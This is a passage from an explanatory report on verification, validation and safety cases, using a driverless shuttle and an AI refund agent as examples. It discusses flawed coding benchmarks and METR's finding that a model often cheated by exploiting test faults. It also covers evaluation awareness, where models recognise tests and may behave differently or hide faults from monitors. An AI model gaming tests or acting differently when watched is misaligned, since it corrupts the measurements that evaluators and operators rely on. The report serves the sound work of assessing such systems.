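4. Decide what a person on board or in the control room can do if the rule turns out to be wrong.
5. Repeat the exercise when the route, the passengers or the vehicle change.

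A common mistake is to ask only the customer. The transport operator may approve the rule, but the people most at risk from the shuttle are outside it and haven't agreed to the rule. It is also a mistake to let only the people who wrote the specification review it, because they will probably miss the same situations they missed while writing it. None of these steps can prove that the list of situations is complete, so the makers also need to watch the system in use.

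### Checking a simulator against the world

Rykiel (1996) argues in *Testing ecological models* that people should decide what a simulator is for, how accurate it must be and in what circumstances before they compare it with reality. He found that the most common problem with ecological and environmental models was that nobody had stated these criteria. There are no universal criteria for such models or for driving simulators.

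Engineers next divide the field data into one set for calibrating the simulator and another for testing it. *Calibration* means adjusting the simulator's parameters until its output fits a set of measurements. *Held-out* data, like a test set in machine learning, is data that was not used for this adjustment, and engineers need it to judge the result. For the shuttle, holding out whole days is better than holding out individual stops, because stops on the same day are not independent.

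Engineers then recreate the held-out runs in the simulator and calculate the errors. Here are four stops on a dry track, for a simulator that assumes braking of 5 m/s².

| Speed | Simulated braking distance | Measured braking distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 1.6 m | 1.7 m | −0.1 m |
| 6 m/s | 3.6 m | 3.5 m | +0.1 m |
| 8 m/s | 6.4 m | 6.7 m | −0.3 m |
| 10 m/s | 10.0 m | 10.5 m | −0.5 m |

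The *mean error* is −0.2 m, so the simulator is slightly optimistic on average. Positive and negative errors partly cancel in a mean, so engineers often also report the *root-mean-square error*, which is the square root of the average squared error. Here it is 0.3 m. The largest error is 0.5 m, at top speed, where the shuttle has the least room. The dry-road proof leaves 3 m to spare, so this simulator is accurate enough for checking the 2 m rule on a dry road. A real comparison would need many more than four stops to be reliable.

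The simulator has been shown to be accurate only at speeds from 4 to 10 m/s on a dry surface. At 10 m/s on the wet road, it would still predict 10 m, but the shuttle would need 20 m to stop. That error is twenty times the largest error in the table. A report that a simulator is "accurate to 0.5 m" is therefore incomplete unless it gives the range of conditions in which that accuracy was shown.

Averages can also hide a failure in the sensor simulation. If every simulated pedestrian is detected at 20 m, while half the real ones are detected at 24 m and half at 16 m, the average detection distances match. But the shuttle needs 17 m to stop safely, so half the real approaches break the rule and none of the simulated ones do. Engineers have to compare the spread of the simulated results, particularly the worst cases, with the spread in the field.

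### Whether anyone can validate a model at all

The earth scientists and philosophers Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. They were concerned with models of groundwater and rock that governments used to judge, for instance, whether a nuclear waste store under Yucca Mountain in Nevada would be safe.

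They use "verify" to mean "establish as true", which they consider possible only in a *closed* system, where the model includes everything that can affect the result. Their example is a promise: "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but a visitor finds nobody home because the writer's mother has died. The promise was sincere but incomplete, because it didn't allow for such an event. A model of the outdoors is always incomplete in the same way.

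Matching the data doesn't show that a model is right, since a different model could give the same output. Two errors can also cancel. For example, a shuttle simulator might assume a reaction time of 0.7 seconds and braking of 6.25 m/s², when the real values are 0.5 seconds and 5 m/s². From 10 m/s, it predicts a stopping distance of 7 + 8 = 15 m, and the real shuttle also stops in 5 + 10 = 15 m. If rain halves the braking, the simulator predicts 23 m but the shuttle needs 25 m, and that 2 m difference is the shuttle's entire clearance.

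They also doubt that test data stay separate from calibration data. In hydrology, modellers calibrated a model on one part of the data and tested it on the other, but the test usually went badly and they adjusted the model again, which made the second part calibration data too. One of the cited follow-up checks is a review of five models whose predictions researchers later compared with events. None of the models had predicted accurately, typically because the modellers had misunderstood the system or because conditions had changed.

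Oreskes and colleagues conclude that observations can *confirm* a model to a greater or lesser degree. A model is more likely to be sound if it has matched observations in many varied comparisons. They would prefer people to call a model's performance good, fair or poor, because "validated" suggests a yes-or-no answer and encourages modellers to answer yes.

Rykiel replies that engineers don't use the word that way. In his definition, a validated model is acceptable for its intended use because it meets stated performance requirements, whether or not its theory is true. If the context changes, the model needs to be validated again, though it remains valid for the original context. Sornette, Davis and colleagues (2007) give a common definition that also ties validation to intended uses, as does the US Department of Defense's.

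The critics had already asked who decides "what is plausible and what is acceptable" if modellers may relax a requirement until the model meets it. And if the stated purpose is to satisfy a regulation, the result is only as good as the regulation. A later article, *Evaluation (not validation) of quantitative models* (Oreskes, 1998), states that "calling a model validated does not make it valid".

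The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest, since Rykiel also accepts that a good fit doesn't show that the mechanism inside the model is correct. His definition works well for the shuttle's brakes, because engineers can repeat a stop as often as they like in the conditions of interest, but badly for nuclear waste, because there is no data from the next ten thousand years to test a model against. In a driving simulator, the brakes are easy to check, but the simulated pedestrians are harder, because real pedestrians may behave differently once driverless shuttles are common. Publishing the criterion before making the comparison partly addresses the critics' question about who sets it.

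### Joining a proof to a check of its model

The wet-road proof gives no guarantee once its assumption fails. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) propose a guarantee that weakens gradually instead. Their three-step method is for vehicles that use camera images to estimate their own position or that of something else.

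**Abstraction.** Engineers divide the possible situations into small tiles, record many of the vision system's estimates in each, and use the frequency of each estimate to calculate a range for its probability. If the shuttle's detector was late in 8 of 200 approaches, the observed rate is 4%, and a standard 95% range for the true rate is 1.7% to 7.7%. Together with the known equations of motion and the control rule, these ranges form an *interval Markov decision process*, which uses ranges of probabilities, as the runway monitor's model of traffic did.

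Verification uses a probabilistic model checker, which finds the least favourable probabilities within the ranges and calculates how likely the system is to satisfy the property under them. This likelihood, 1 − β, is a lower limit. For the original environment, it already gives a guarantee that depends on the confidence level, 1 − α, at which the engineers calculated the ranges.

To validate the model, engineers collect new data where they intend to use the system and calculate how probable it is that the new environment fits the model's probability ranges. They start by treating all probabilities as equally plausible, update this belief with the new counts, and draw many random values from the updated distribution. The share of values inside the ranges is their confidence, 1 − γ, that the model still applies.

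For example, if the detector is late in 12 of 100 approaches in a second town, the updated probability that its true late rate there lies between 1.7% and 7.7% is only about 5%, so the old guarantee almost certainly doesn't apply there. If it is late in 4 of 100, the same as the original rate, that probability is still only about 87%, because 100 approaches are too few to rule out a somewhat different true rate.

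Together the steps give a guarantee with one probability inside another:

P[ P(a run satisfies φ) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − γ

The inner probability concerns what happens on a run, and the outer one concerns whether the model fits the environment. Engineers have to trade one against the other, because wider ranges make the model more likely to fit a new environment but also include worse cases that the model checker must cover, which lowers the guaranteed level of safety.

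Peper and colleagues tried the method on two simulated systems. In one, an agent had to get within 2 units of a target in a 12-by-12-unit square, within 100 steps and without hitting two barriers. It had its own position but only noisy estimates of the target's. The team divided the square into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. With α at 5%, the method guaranteed a success probability of at least 69% from the far corner and 84% from a point near the target.

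They then ran the agent in its original environment and in ten altered ones, where they had added a constant error to the estimates.

| Environment | Runs that succeeded | Confidence that the model applies |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, four sets of data | 100% | 65% to 78% |
| Estimates off by 2.45 to 3 units, ten sets | from 50.5% down to 2.5% | 0% in every set |

The separation is perfect, but the test was easy. Even the smallest error tested exceeded the 2-unit distance that counted as success, and the team left out smaller errors because it was unsure whether they fell outside the model. The results therefore show that the method detects a disastrous change, but not whether it detects a mild one, such as a slightly dirty lens, which engineers would also like to be warned about.

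The other system was a standard exercise in which a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out. A neural network estimated the car's position from noisy pictures, and a second network chose the throttle. With 1,008 tiles and 100 pictures in each, the method guaranteed with a probability of 99.91% that the car would reach the top within 200 steps. The paper gives this figure for two starting states, both well up the slope with the car already moving towards the goal at or near its top speed. The validation data came from pictures with the same level of noise as the originals, so they don't test a changed environment.

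The guarantee also depends heavily on tile size. In a separate comparison on the first system, halving the tile width from 1 unit to 0.5 raised the guaranteed probability of success from 3.6% to 99.98%. A low figure can therefore reflect a coarse model instead of a dangerous system. Finer tiles need more data and computing time, and each added quantity describing the situation multiplies the number of tiles. Peper and colleagues consider this the method's main limitation.

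Another problem is that the theorem requires confidence that the new system fits the model as a whole, while the reported figure is the median confidence over all tiles. The median was used because tiles with little data gave unstable results. With a median of 78%, confidence could still be close to zero in some tiles, and for the shuttle those could be the tiles where children step off the kerb. For now the method is probably more useful for warning that a model no longer fits than for guaranteeing that it does.

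### The finished system and the road record

Once the specification and models pass these checks, the makers still have to find out how well the real shuttle serves people. They could first run it on the actual route with staff on board, then open it to the public at quiet times, and extend the service only when it has met criteria set in advance. At each stage they should record the outcomes people care about, including falls, near misses, blocked pavements and abandoned trips.

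Driverless taxis have now driven far enough to be compared with human drivers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has published results for over 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco area. It multiplied the human crash rate for those areas by the distance its cars had driven, then compared the result with the number of crashes its cars were in, regardless of fault. Dividing the published number of avoided crashes by the percentage reduction gives the approximate number expected from human drivers over the same distance.

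| Crashes | Reduction | Expected of human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 95% (55 fewer) | about 58 | about 3 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% (357 fewer) | about 435 | about 78 |
| Any injury | 82% (841 fewer) | about 1,026 | about 185 |

Chance can't easily explain differences this large. With only three serious crashes, the long-run average could be as high as nine, but that would still be about 85% below the human figure. Deaths are rarer, and the mileage is only now approaching the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed just to show parity with human drivers.

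The comparison depends on a suitable human benchmark. If human drivers crash four times per million miles on city streets and once per million on motorways, and drive equally on both, their average is 2.5. A fleet that kept to motorways and crashed twice per million miles would beat that average but crash twice as often as human drivers on the same roads. Waymo (2023) acknowledged this problem after its first million miles, and listed road type, traffic, pedestrian density, weather and time of day as factors a fair comparison must account for. It also noted that people don't report every minor bump, so comparing all of a company's contacts with only the reported human ones would be unfair to the company. The later comparisons use Waymo's human benchmarks for surface streets, and the company updates them in step with the crash reports that the US road safety regulator requires.

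The company calculated these figures itself. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* describes a peer-reviewed study of an earlier 56 million miles, which found 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer crashes at intersections. Peer review is a useful check on the method, but it doesn't settle whether the data are complete. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates think the data are incomplete.

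The design leaves other questions open. The benchmark is an average driver, and that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so it is easier to beat than a sober and attentive driver. The company also kept changing its software, so the older miles are weaker evidence about the cars now on the road. Crash counts also don't measure whether the cars meet other needs, such as letting an ambulance through.

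A safety record from one place is weak evidence about another, which needs a record of its own. Waymo says its results held up as it added airports and the different road layouts of Atlanta, where it reported 86% fewer crashes with injuries over 5.4 million miles. That distance is still too short to show much about serious crashes, because human drivers would have had about 1.2 of them, and an equally safe fleet would have none about 30% of the time. Waymo's record is an encouraging sign of what is possible, but it doesn't validate the shuttle, which is a different vehicle with different sensors and a different route.

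### Monitoring for changed conditions

Conditions keep changing after validation, so the makers need to monitor the assumptions as well as the outcomes. If they waited for crashes to show that the brakes are weaker in rain, they would find out later, and people could be hurt first.

Braking is hard to monitor because a gentle stop at 1.5 m/s² doesn't show whether the shuttle could have braked at 3.85 m/s². The shuttle could brake hard briefly while empty as it leaves the depot, and combine the result with a rain sensor and a measurement of wheel slip. If the available braking falls to 2.5 m/s², a speed limit of 8.3 m/s restores the 2 m clearance, provided the detector still works at 20 m. Rain may well affect the camera too, and if the detection range falls to 15 m, the limit drops to about 6.9 m/s.

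The makers can monitor the detector by counting late detections. At the validated rate of 4%, a shuttle that makes 200 approaches a day should average 8 late detections a day. An alarm set at 17 would sound by chance only about once a year. If the rate doubles, the alarm sounds on nearly half of all days, and the makers learn of the change within the week. A rise from 4% to 5% adds only two late detections a day, too few to notice in the daily count. Over a month it adds 60 to an expected 240, about four times the standard deviation, so the makers should check the monthly total as well.

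This count, like any score based on the shuttle's own detector, misses obstacles that the detector never reported. Someone therefore also has to check the camera's record against an independent sensor or review a random sample of the footage.

Some changes don't appear in any sensor reading. If the operator adds a stop at a hospital, the road, the brakes and the detector may behave as before, but more of the passengers will be frail, and braking that a student barely notices could break someone's hip. The operator has to tell the makers about the new stop, and the makers have to go back to the specification.

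## Applying the three terms to general-purpose AI agents

A general-purpose AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can read files, run programs or send messages to reach a goal that a user types in ordinary words. The same agent might repair a program on Monday and plan a wedding on Tuesday. Users change what the agent is for many times a day without telling anyone, whereas an operator who changes the shuttle's purpose by adding a hospital stop can tell its makers.

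Suppose the shuttle's operator buys a general-purpose AI agent to handle refund claims. The agent reads a passenger's message, looks up the journey, and either pays a refund of up to £20 or passes the claim to staff. The company that trained the underlying model does not know the shuttle exists.

### What each word can still mean

In NIST's 2025 outline, validation requires a known use case and context. The company that trained the model doesn't know these for the refund desk, while the operator does but can't see how the model works or what data went into it. NIST describes this split as a general obstacle in AI supply chains. A claim to have validated a model is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the use.

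The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit supported by AI companies, compares general-purpose models with a classifier that looks for pneumonia in X-rays. The classifier takes one kind of picture and gives one kind of answer, so people can list in advance what it should do and how it might do harm. Nobody can write that list for a general-purpose model, which accepts any text and may produce any text or action.

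Verification needs a specification. The operator's specification might read, "Be generous to passengers who had a bad journey, but don't let people take advantage." Two careful staff members applying it could disagree about many claims. Only parts of such an instruction are precise enough to check, and the same is true of the behaviour documents that AI companies publish. NIST accepts that some requirements will never become testable criteria.

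Formal verification is even further off. NIST writes that it is "not generally achievable" for large models. The Forum, whose members build such models, agrees. The networks in the 2026 verification competition were all far smaller than these models.

The operator can still verify the ordinary code around the model. A payment program that rejects any payment above £20 enforces that limit whatever the model writes, and engineers can prove that it does. They should also prove that it enforces a monthly limit for each passenger, or the agent could pay the same person £20 forty times.

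Testing remains possible, but each result applies only to one version of the model, so the count of failure-free runs restarts at zero whenever the supplier replaces it. NIST calls evaluation results time-bound for reasons that include changes to the model and to the agent's surroundings. It adds that evaluators often can't test the parts of an AI system separately and combine the results, because it is hard to predict how a model will affect everything built on top of it.

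Most claims about agents therefore rest on tests of the whole system, and three recent cases show how such tests can mislead.

### A benchmark that rejected correct answers

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 real faults from open-source Python projects. The agent reads a description of the fault and changes the program. Hidden tests, which serve as the oracle, then check that the fault is gone and that nothing else has broken. Three software engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

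In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

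| Flaw | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 49 | the tests look for a function by a name that the description never mentions |
| Tests too wide | 26 | the tests cover three faults, but the description covers one |
| Other | 7 | |

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI picked because a good model often failed them. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, so an agent that solved every sound problem and failed every flawed one would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so much of the apparent room for improvement may have depended on guessing what the flawed tests required.

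Some models had evidently been trained on some of the tasks, so they didn't have to guess. OpenAI also tested its own GPT-5.2 and models from Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce the official repair or the exact text of some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

Together the two defects can reverse a ranking. Suppose agent B has memorized the official answers to the 82 flawed problems, while agent A solves none of them. Of the other 418 problems, A solves 90% and B only 80%. A then scores about 75% overall and B about 83%. Someone who used these scores to choose an agent for programs neither had seen would pick the worse one.

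The 3/n rule and similar rules assume that the oracle judges each run correctly and that the sample resembles future work. Flawed tests break the first assumption and remembered answers break the second, and more attempts don't help with either. OpenAI's audit examined problems that o3 often failed, so it could find tests that were too strict, but tests that accept bad repairs would mostly be among the 362 problems it left out.

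OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in the meantime. The company has since also found serious problems in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks, according to a second-hand account, NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.

### One agent with three time horizons

Even with a working oracle, somebody has to decide what counts as success. METR (2026), a non-profit research group, faced this problem when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June. METR's usual measure is the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

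GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
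| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | |

An invented example shows how one set of runs can lead to such different answers. An agent makes ten attempts at each of three task lengths.

| Task length | Honest successes | Cheating attempts | Honest failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 hours | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 hours | 2 | 6 | 2 |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rates are 90%, 60% and 20%, and interpolating on a logarithmic scale puts the 50% horizon at about 5.7 hours. If the testers discard the cheating attempts, the rates are 90%, 75% and 50%, and the horizon is 16 hours, although only four attempts at that length remain. If cheating counts as success, the rates are 90%, 80% and 80%. These all stay above 50%, so any horizon is a guess about tasks longer than those tested.

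This is mainly a problem of validity, meaning whether the number measures what its readers think it measures. The first method measures how often the agent does the job within the rules, which is what the shuttle's operator would want to know. It may understate the agent's ability, since an agent that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly. The third measures how often the agent passes by any means. Discarding the attempts skews the sample, because cheating isn't spread evenly over the tasks. It left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks.

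Readers can't see any of this from the intervals. The first method's interval ends at 40 hours, while the third method gives over 270 hours. A confidence interval accounts for random sampling variation under a given definition of success, but not for uncertainty about which definition to use.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model's software skills were not far beyond those of other leading models. OpenAI had the legal right to review the published text. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

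### An agent that recognises the test

Brakes work the same way for a dummy pedestrian as for a real one, but a language model reads the test material, which often looks artificial. When a model recognises that it is probably in a test, researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. A single run can't show how common this is in other models, but the sampling calculations in earlier sections assumed there was none. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, though it gave no rate.

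Recognising a test is a problem only if the agent behaves differently as a result. An agent may notice a test and do exactly what it would have done anyway.

Suppose the refund agent mishandles 2% of real claims but makes no errors when it recognises a test. If it recognises a random fifth of the tests, the operator measures an error rate of 1.6%, which is tolerably close. If it recognises all of them, it passes all 1,000 tests, and the operator concludes that the error rate is below 0.3%. Recognition probably isn't random, either. A test designed to tempt an agent into drastic action looks less like ordinary work than a routine claim does, so the agent may recognise the tests that matter most.

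The assumption that fails is that test runs and real runs come from the same distribution. Engineers who test a shuttle only at midday also violate this assumption, but they can run more tests in the evening. In this case, the testing itself causes the difference, so a larger test of the same kind repeats the error.

Operators can reduce the problem by testing on copies of real claims, which contain nothing artificial. Developers can also monitor the agent in use. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring of its own staff's use had found incidents in which the model misbehaved quite openly. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR would worry that it had learned to hide them. METR doubts that outside testers could tell before release whether the faults were gone or hidden without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

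### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, treat this as a reason to stop relying on tests alone. Testing, they argue, can't easily rule out a system that detects the test and behaves well for its duration. They want developers of the most capable systems to provide quantitative guarantees, built from three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
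- a *safety specification*, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that anyone can audit.

The proof of the shuttle's 2 m rule already has this form. The equations of motion are the world model, the rule is the specification, and the algebra serves as the verifier.

The proposal doesn't require anyone to understand the AI system. Suppose an enormous neural network draws up each day's timetable for a fleet of shuttles that share a single-lane tunnel. Nobody can verify the network, but a short program can check every timetable and reject any that puts two shuttles in the tunnel at once. The proof concerns the output, so the limits on network size don't apply.

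Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part on a scale.

| Part | Lowest level | A level in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | none | cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification (0 to 7) | none | hand-written rules for a few limited properties | everything people might want, in every context |
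| Verifier (0 to 10) | no quantitative guarantee | an automatic search for failures | a proven bound on failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They consider a verifier strong only from level 8, where the tool can show how much of the system's behaviour it has not yet covered. Falsification, as described in this report, is at about level 4.

They also cite the history of bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison favours theory over trial and error, but bridge engineers could rely on the physics of steel and stone, and there is no comparable science for predicting what happens after an agent sends someone an email.

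### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. His example is the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers used formal methods to show that its onboard software was free of certain faults, but nobody proved that the spacecraft would land. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, which have failed about half the time. Perfect software would therefore cut the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

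He also thinks the threats that matter most are too complicated to model. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes of the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect model, somebody would have to measure the starting state, and a Google project that mapped only about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the proposal, argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it can claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. The shuttle's proof likewise covers any braking of at least 3.85 m/s² without predicting the actual figure. To account for human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing possible behaviours and proving the system safe for all of them.

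This answers Dickson's point about simulating whole bodies, but a cautious model also restricts what the system can do. If the shuttle's makers assume that a pedestrian may do anything, including run straight at the shuttle at 6 m/s, then with detection at 20 m and dry-road braking, its top speed has to fall from 10 m/s to about 6.4 m/s to keep its distance. That is slow but usable, because there is a limit to how fast people run. Nobody knows a similar limit on what the reader of a message might do with it, and nothing could be proved safe under a model that allows everything.

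Errors in the model also build up over time. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is actually safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 1,000, this lower bound is 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. An agent that acts once a second takes 1,000 steps in about 17 minutes.

The defence suggests proving less at a time, by showing only that, for the next couple of steps, a simpler backup system could still bring everything to safety. The shuttle's monitor does this when it triggers full braking at 18 m. The method suits machines that can stop, but an agent that has paid a refund or posted a message may have no safe fallback.

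### Whether anyone can specify harm

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the person who takes it, so the rule requires a very detailed world model. The developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. People also disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable substitute may match human judgement in normal cases but diverge from it once a capable system optimizes for the substitute, as with the shuttle that earned its points in an empty car park.

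Dickson considers misinformation even harder. A genuine photograph can mislead people when somebody posts it out of context, and the modeller can't know in advance whose mind to model.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends that approach but calls it unpromising for safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. The paper proposes using it for electricity grids, supply chains and secure software instead, where people understand the system and can say which states it must avoid.

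In a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues more broadly that the three parts only move the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time analysing threats directly. The defenders reply that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. Both points are fair. Moving the problem is useful if the new problem is easier to solve. A model of a power grid is easier to check than a neural network, but a model of everyone who might read an agent's messages is not.

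### Where the work stands in 2026

Verification has advanced the most of the three. Tegmark's *Provably Safe AI* reports that AI systems asked to write programs together with proofs succeed 82% of the time in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. A failed attempt does little harm because the proof checker rejects it, whereas a flawed benchmark can pass bad work. But a program with a valid proof can still do the wrong thing if its specification is wrong.

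World models are less developed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research topic but says that sound models of physical processes "remain challenging to construct". Replying to Dickson, Omohundro accepts that moving to provably safe technology will be hard, and argues that engineers should design new systems so that proofs about them are possible. This approach is more realistic for a new payment system than for the language models already in use.

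The largest public test of the idea, *Safeguarded AI*, has changed its plan. Dalrymple led the programme, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded with £59 million. The original plan was to combine world models and proofs into a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check the actions of other AI agents. One arm would build tools for writing models and checking proofs, a second would do the machine learning, and a third would test the results in real industries.

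In late 2025 the agency dropped the machine-learning arm, for which it had advertised £18 million, and expanded the tools arm instead. In an interview, ARIA (2025) explained that many of the capabilities it had meant to fund would probably arrive soon anyway. Nora Ammann has since taken over as programme director, and ARIA expects the programme's first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. These are sensible choices because a chip or a communication protocol can be specified precisely, but they leave general-purpose agents without a guarantee.

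### Validating one deployment at a time

The other option is to validate the agent for one specific task, as in the refund desk example, rather than in general.

The operator first writes down the need, which is to pay passengers with a fair claim quickly and not to pay others. It then restricts the agent to reading journey records and proposing payments. The verified payment program enforces the limits on those payments.

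Next, the operator draws 600 claims at random from the past year and has the agent decide each one without paying anybody. Two staff members judge every decision separately, and a third settles their disagreements. Suppose they find 12 wrong decisions. The error rate is 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 3.5%. If 40 of the claims came from wheelchair users and the agent got them all right, its error rate for those users could still be as high as 7%. The report should give that figure too, because the overall error rate doesn't show it.

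It should also give the rate at which the two judges disagreed. If they differed on 10% of claims, the 2% depends heavily on the third person's opinion.

When the supplier changes the model, the operator runs the test again. If the error rate rises from 2% to 4% on 600 new claims, that is about 12 extra errors, roughly twice the difference that chance alone would often produce, so the operator might not notice the change. Testing both versions on the same claims makes a difference easier to detect. The operator should also set some claims aside until it has finished adjusting its instructions, as with a test set in machine learning.

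NIST wants reports on AI evaluations to explain what the evaluators could and couldn't measure, how accurate and general the results are, which circumstances affected them, and why the evaluators made their choices. For the refund desk, that might take three sentences: "On 600 claims from the past year, this version made the wrong decision in 2% of cases (95% interval 1% to 3.5%). We did not test claims in languages other than English or deliberate fraud. This result no longer applies if the supplier changes the model or we change the refund policy."

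NIST's August 2026 draft, AI 200-2, takes the same approach. It proposes a four-stage method for organizations to build assessments from their own objectives, for agents as well as simpler systems. The draft is a framework for designing tests and doesn't set a level that a system must reach.

The developer has to test for some risks that validating each deployment would miss. A model that could help somebody plan a cyberattack can do so wherever it runs, but testing it on the refund desk's 600 claims would not show this. The Frontier Model Forum therefore separates tests of models from tests of the systems built on them. For the most serious dangers, it recommends working out how an attacker might use the model, involving specialists such as microbiologists, and comparing the model with the tools an attacker already has. Other risks appear only in the finished application, so the operator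 has to look for them there.

The main objection to this approach is the amount of work it takes. People buy a general-purpose agent so that they don't have to define each task, and an office that uses one for thirty kinds of work won't run thirty studies. It could instead sort the work by what the agent is allowed to do. Sending money, for example, needs much more checking than drafting a letter that a person will read before sending it.

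A small operator with only 50 past claims can't show that the agent's error rate is below about 6%, even if the agent gets every claim right. Several operators could pool their claims, but only if their refund policies and passengers are similar enough for one operator's results to apply to another. Otherwise, the small operator can have staff approve each payment and count the agent's errors until it has enough claims to decide whether the agent can work alone.

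## Judging a claim that a system has been assured

The shuttle's maker can now offer a proof, a thousand track runs, a simulator that matches the dry track to within half a metre, and notes from a trial with passengers. An insurer or a city council has to decide what it can conclude from this evidence. Safety-critical industries usually present such evidence in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use, together with the evidence for it. When the argument concerns safety, people call it a safety case.

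Definitions of a safety case agree more closely than definitions of validation. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes one as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the phrase "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context", and *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* uses "safe enough in a given operational context". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also ties the argument to a particular training or deployment context. The words "acceptably" and "enough" mean that somebody has to state a tolerable level of risk, since no evidence could count against the case without one.

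### The parts of a case

The makers first have to choose the boundary between the system and its environment. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, warns that if the boundary is too narrow, nobody deals with some of the risks the designer is responsible for. For example, if the makers leave out the control room, they may never ask what happens when one staff member watches six shuttles. If the boundary is too wide, they have to answer for things they can't control, such as how other people drive.

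Engineers also usually limit the argument to stated operating conditions and intended use, excluding deliberate abuse. The limit on use deserves close scrutiny, because people will eventually step in front of a driverless shuttle just to make it stop.

Suppose the makers claim that the shuttle is acceptably safe to carry passengers on one route, in daylight, on dry roads. A small case for this might have four parts.

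| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Assumption | Who should check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping 2 m from obstacles protects people on this route | those affected judged recorded and simulated runs | their verdicts, and the results of the passenger trial | the runs included the awkward situations | passengers, pedestrians and someone who didn't write the rule |
| The shuttle keeps 2 m away whenever the proof's assumptions hold | algebra | the proof | the equations describe the vehicle | an engineer from outside the team |
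| Those assumptions hold on this route | none failed in 1,000 encounters | measurements of speed, reaction time, braking, detection and obstacles | the encounters represent daily service | someone free to choose the days and the instruments |
| Staff will notice if they stop holding | alarms cover braking and late detections | drills in which engineers trigger each alarm | staff respond on ordinary days too | the operator, without warning |

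Each entry in the assumption column is itself a claim and needs either supporting evidence or an explicit statement that there is none.

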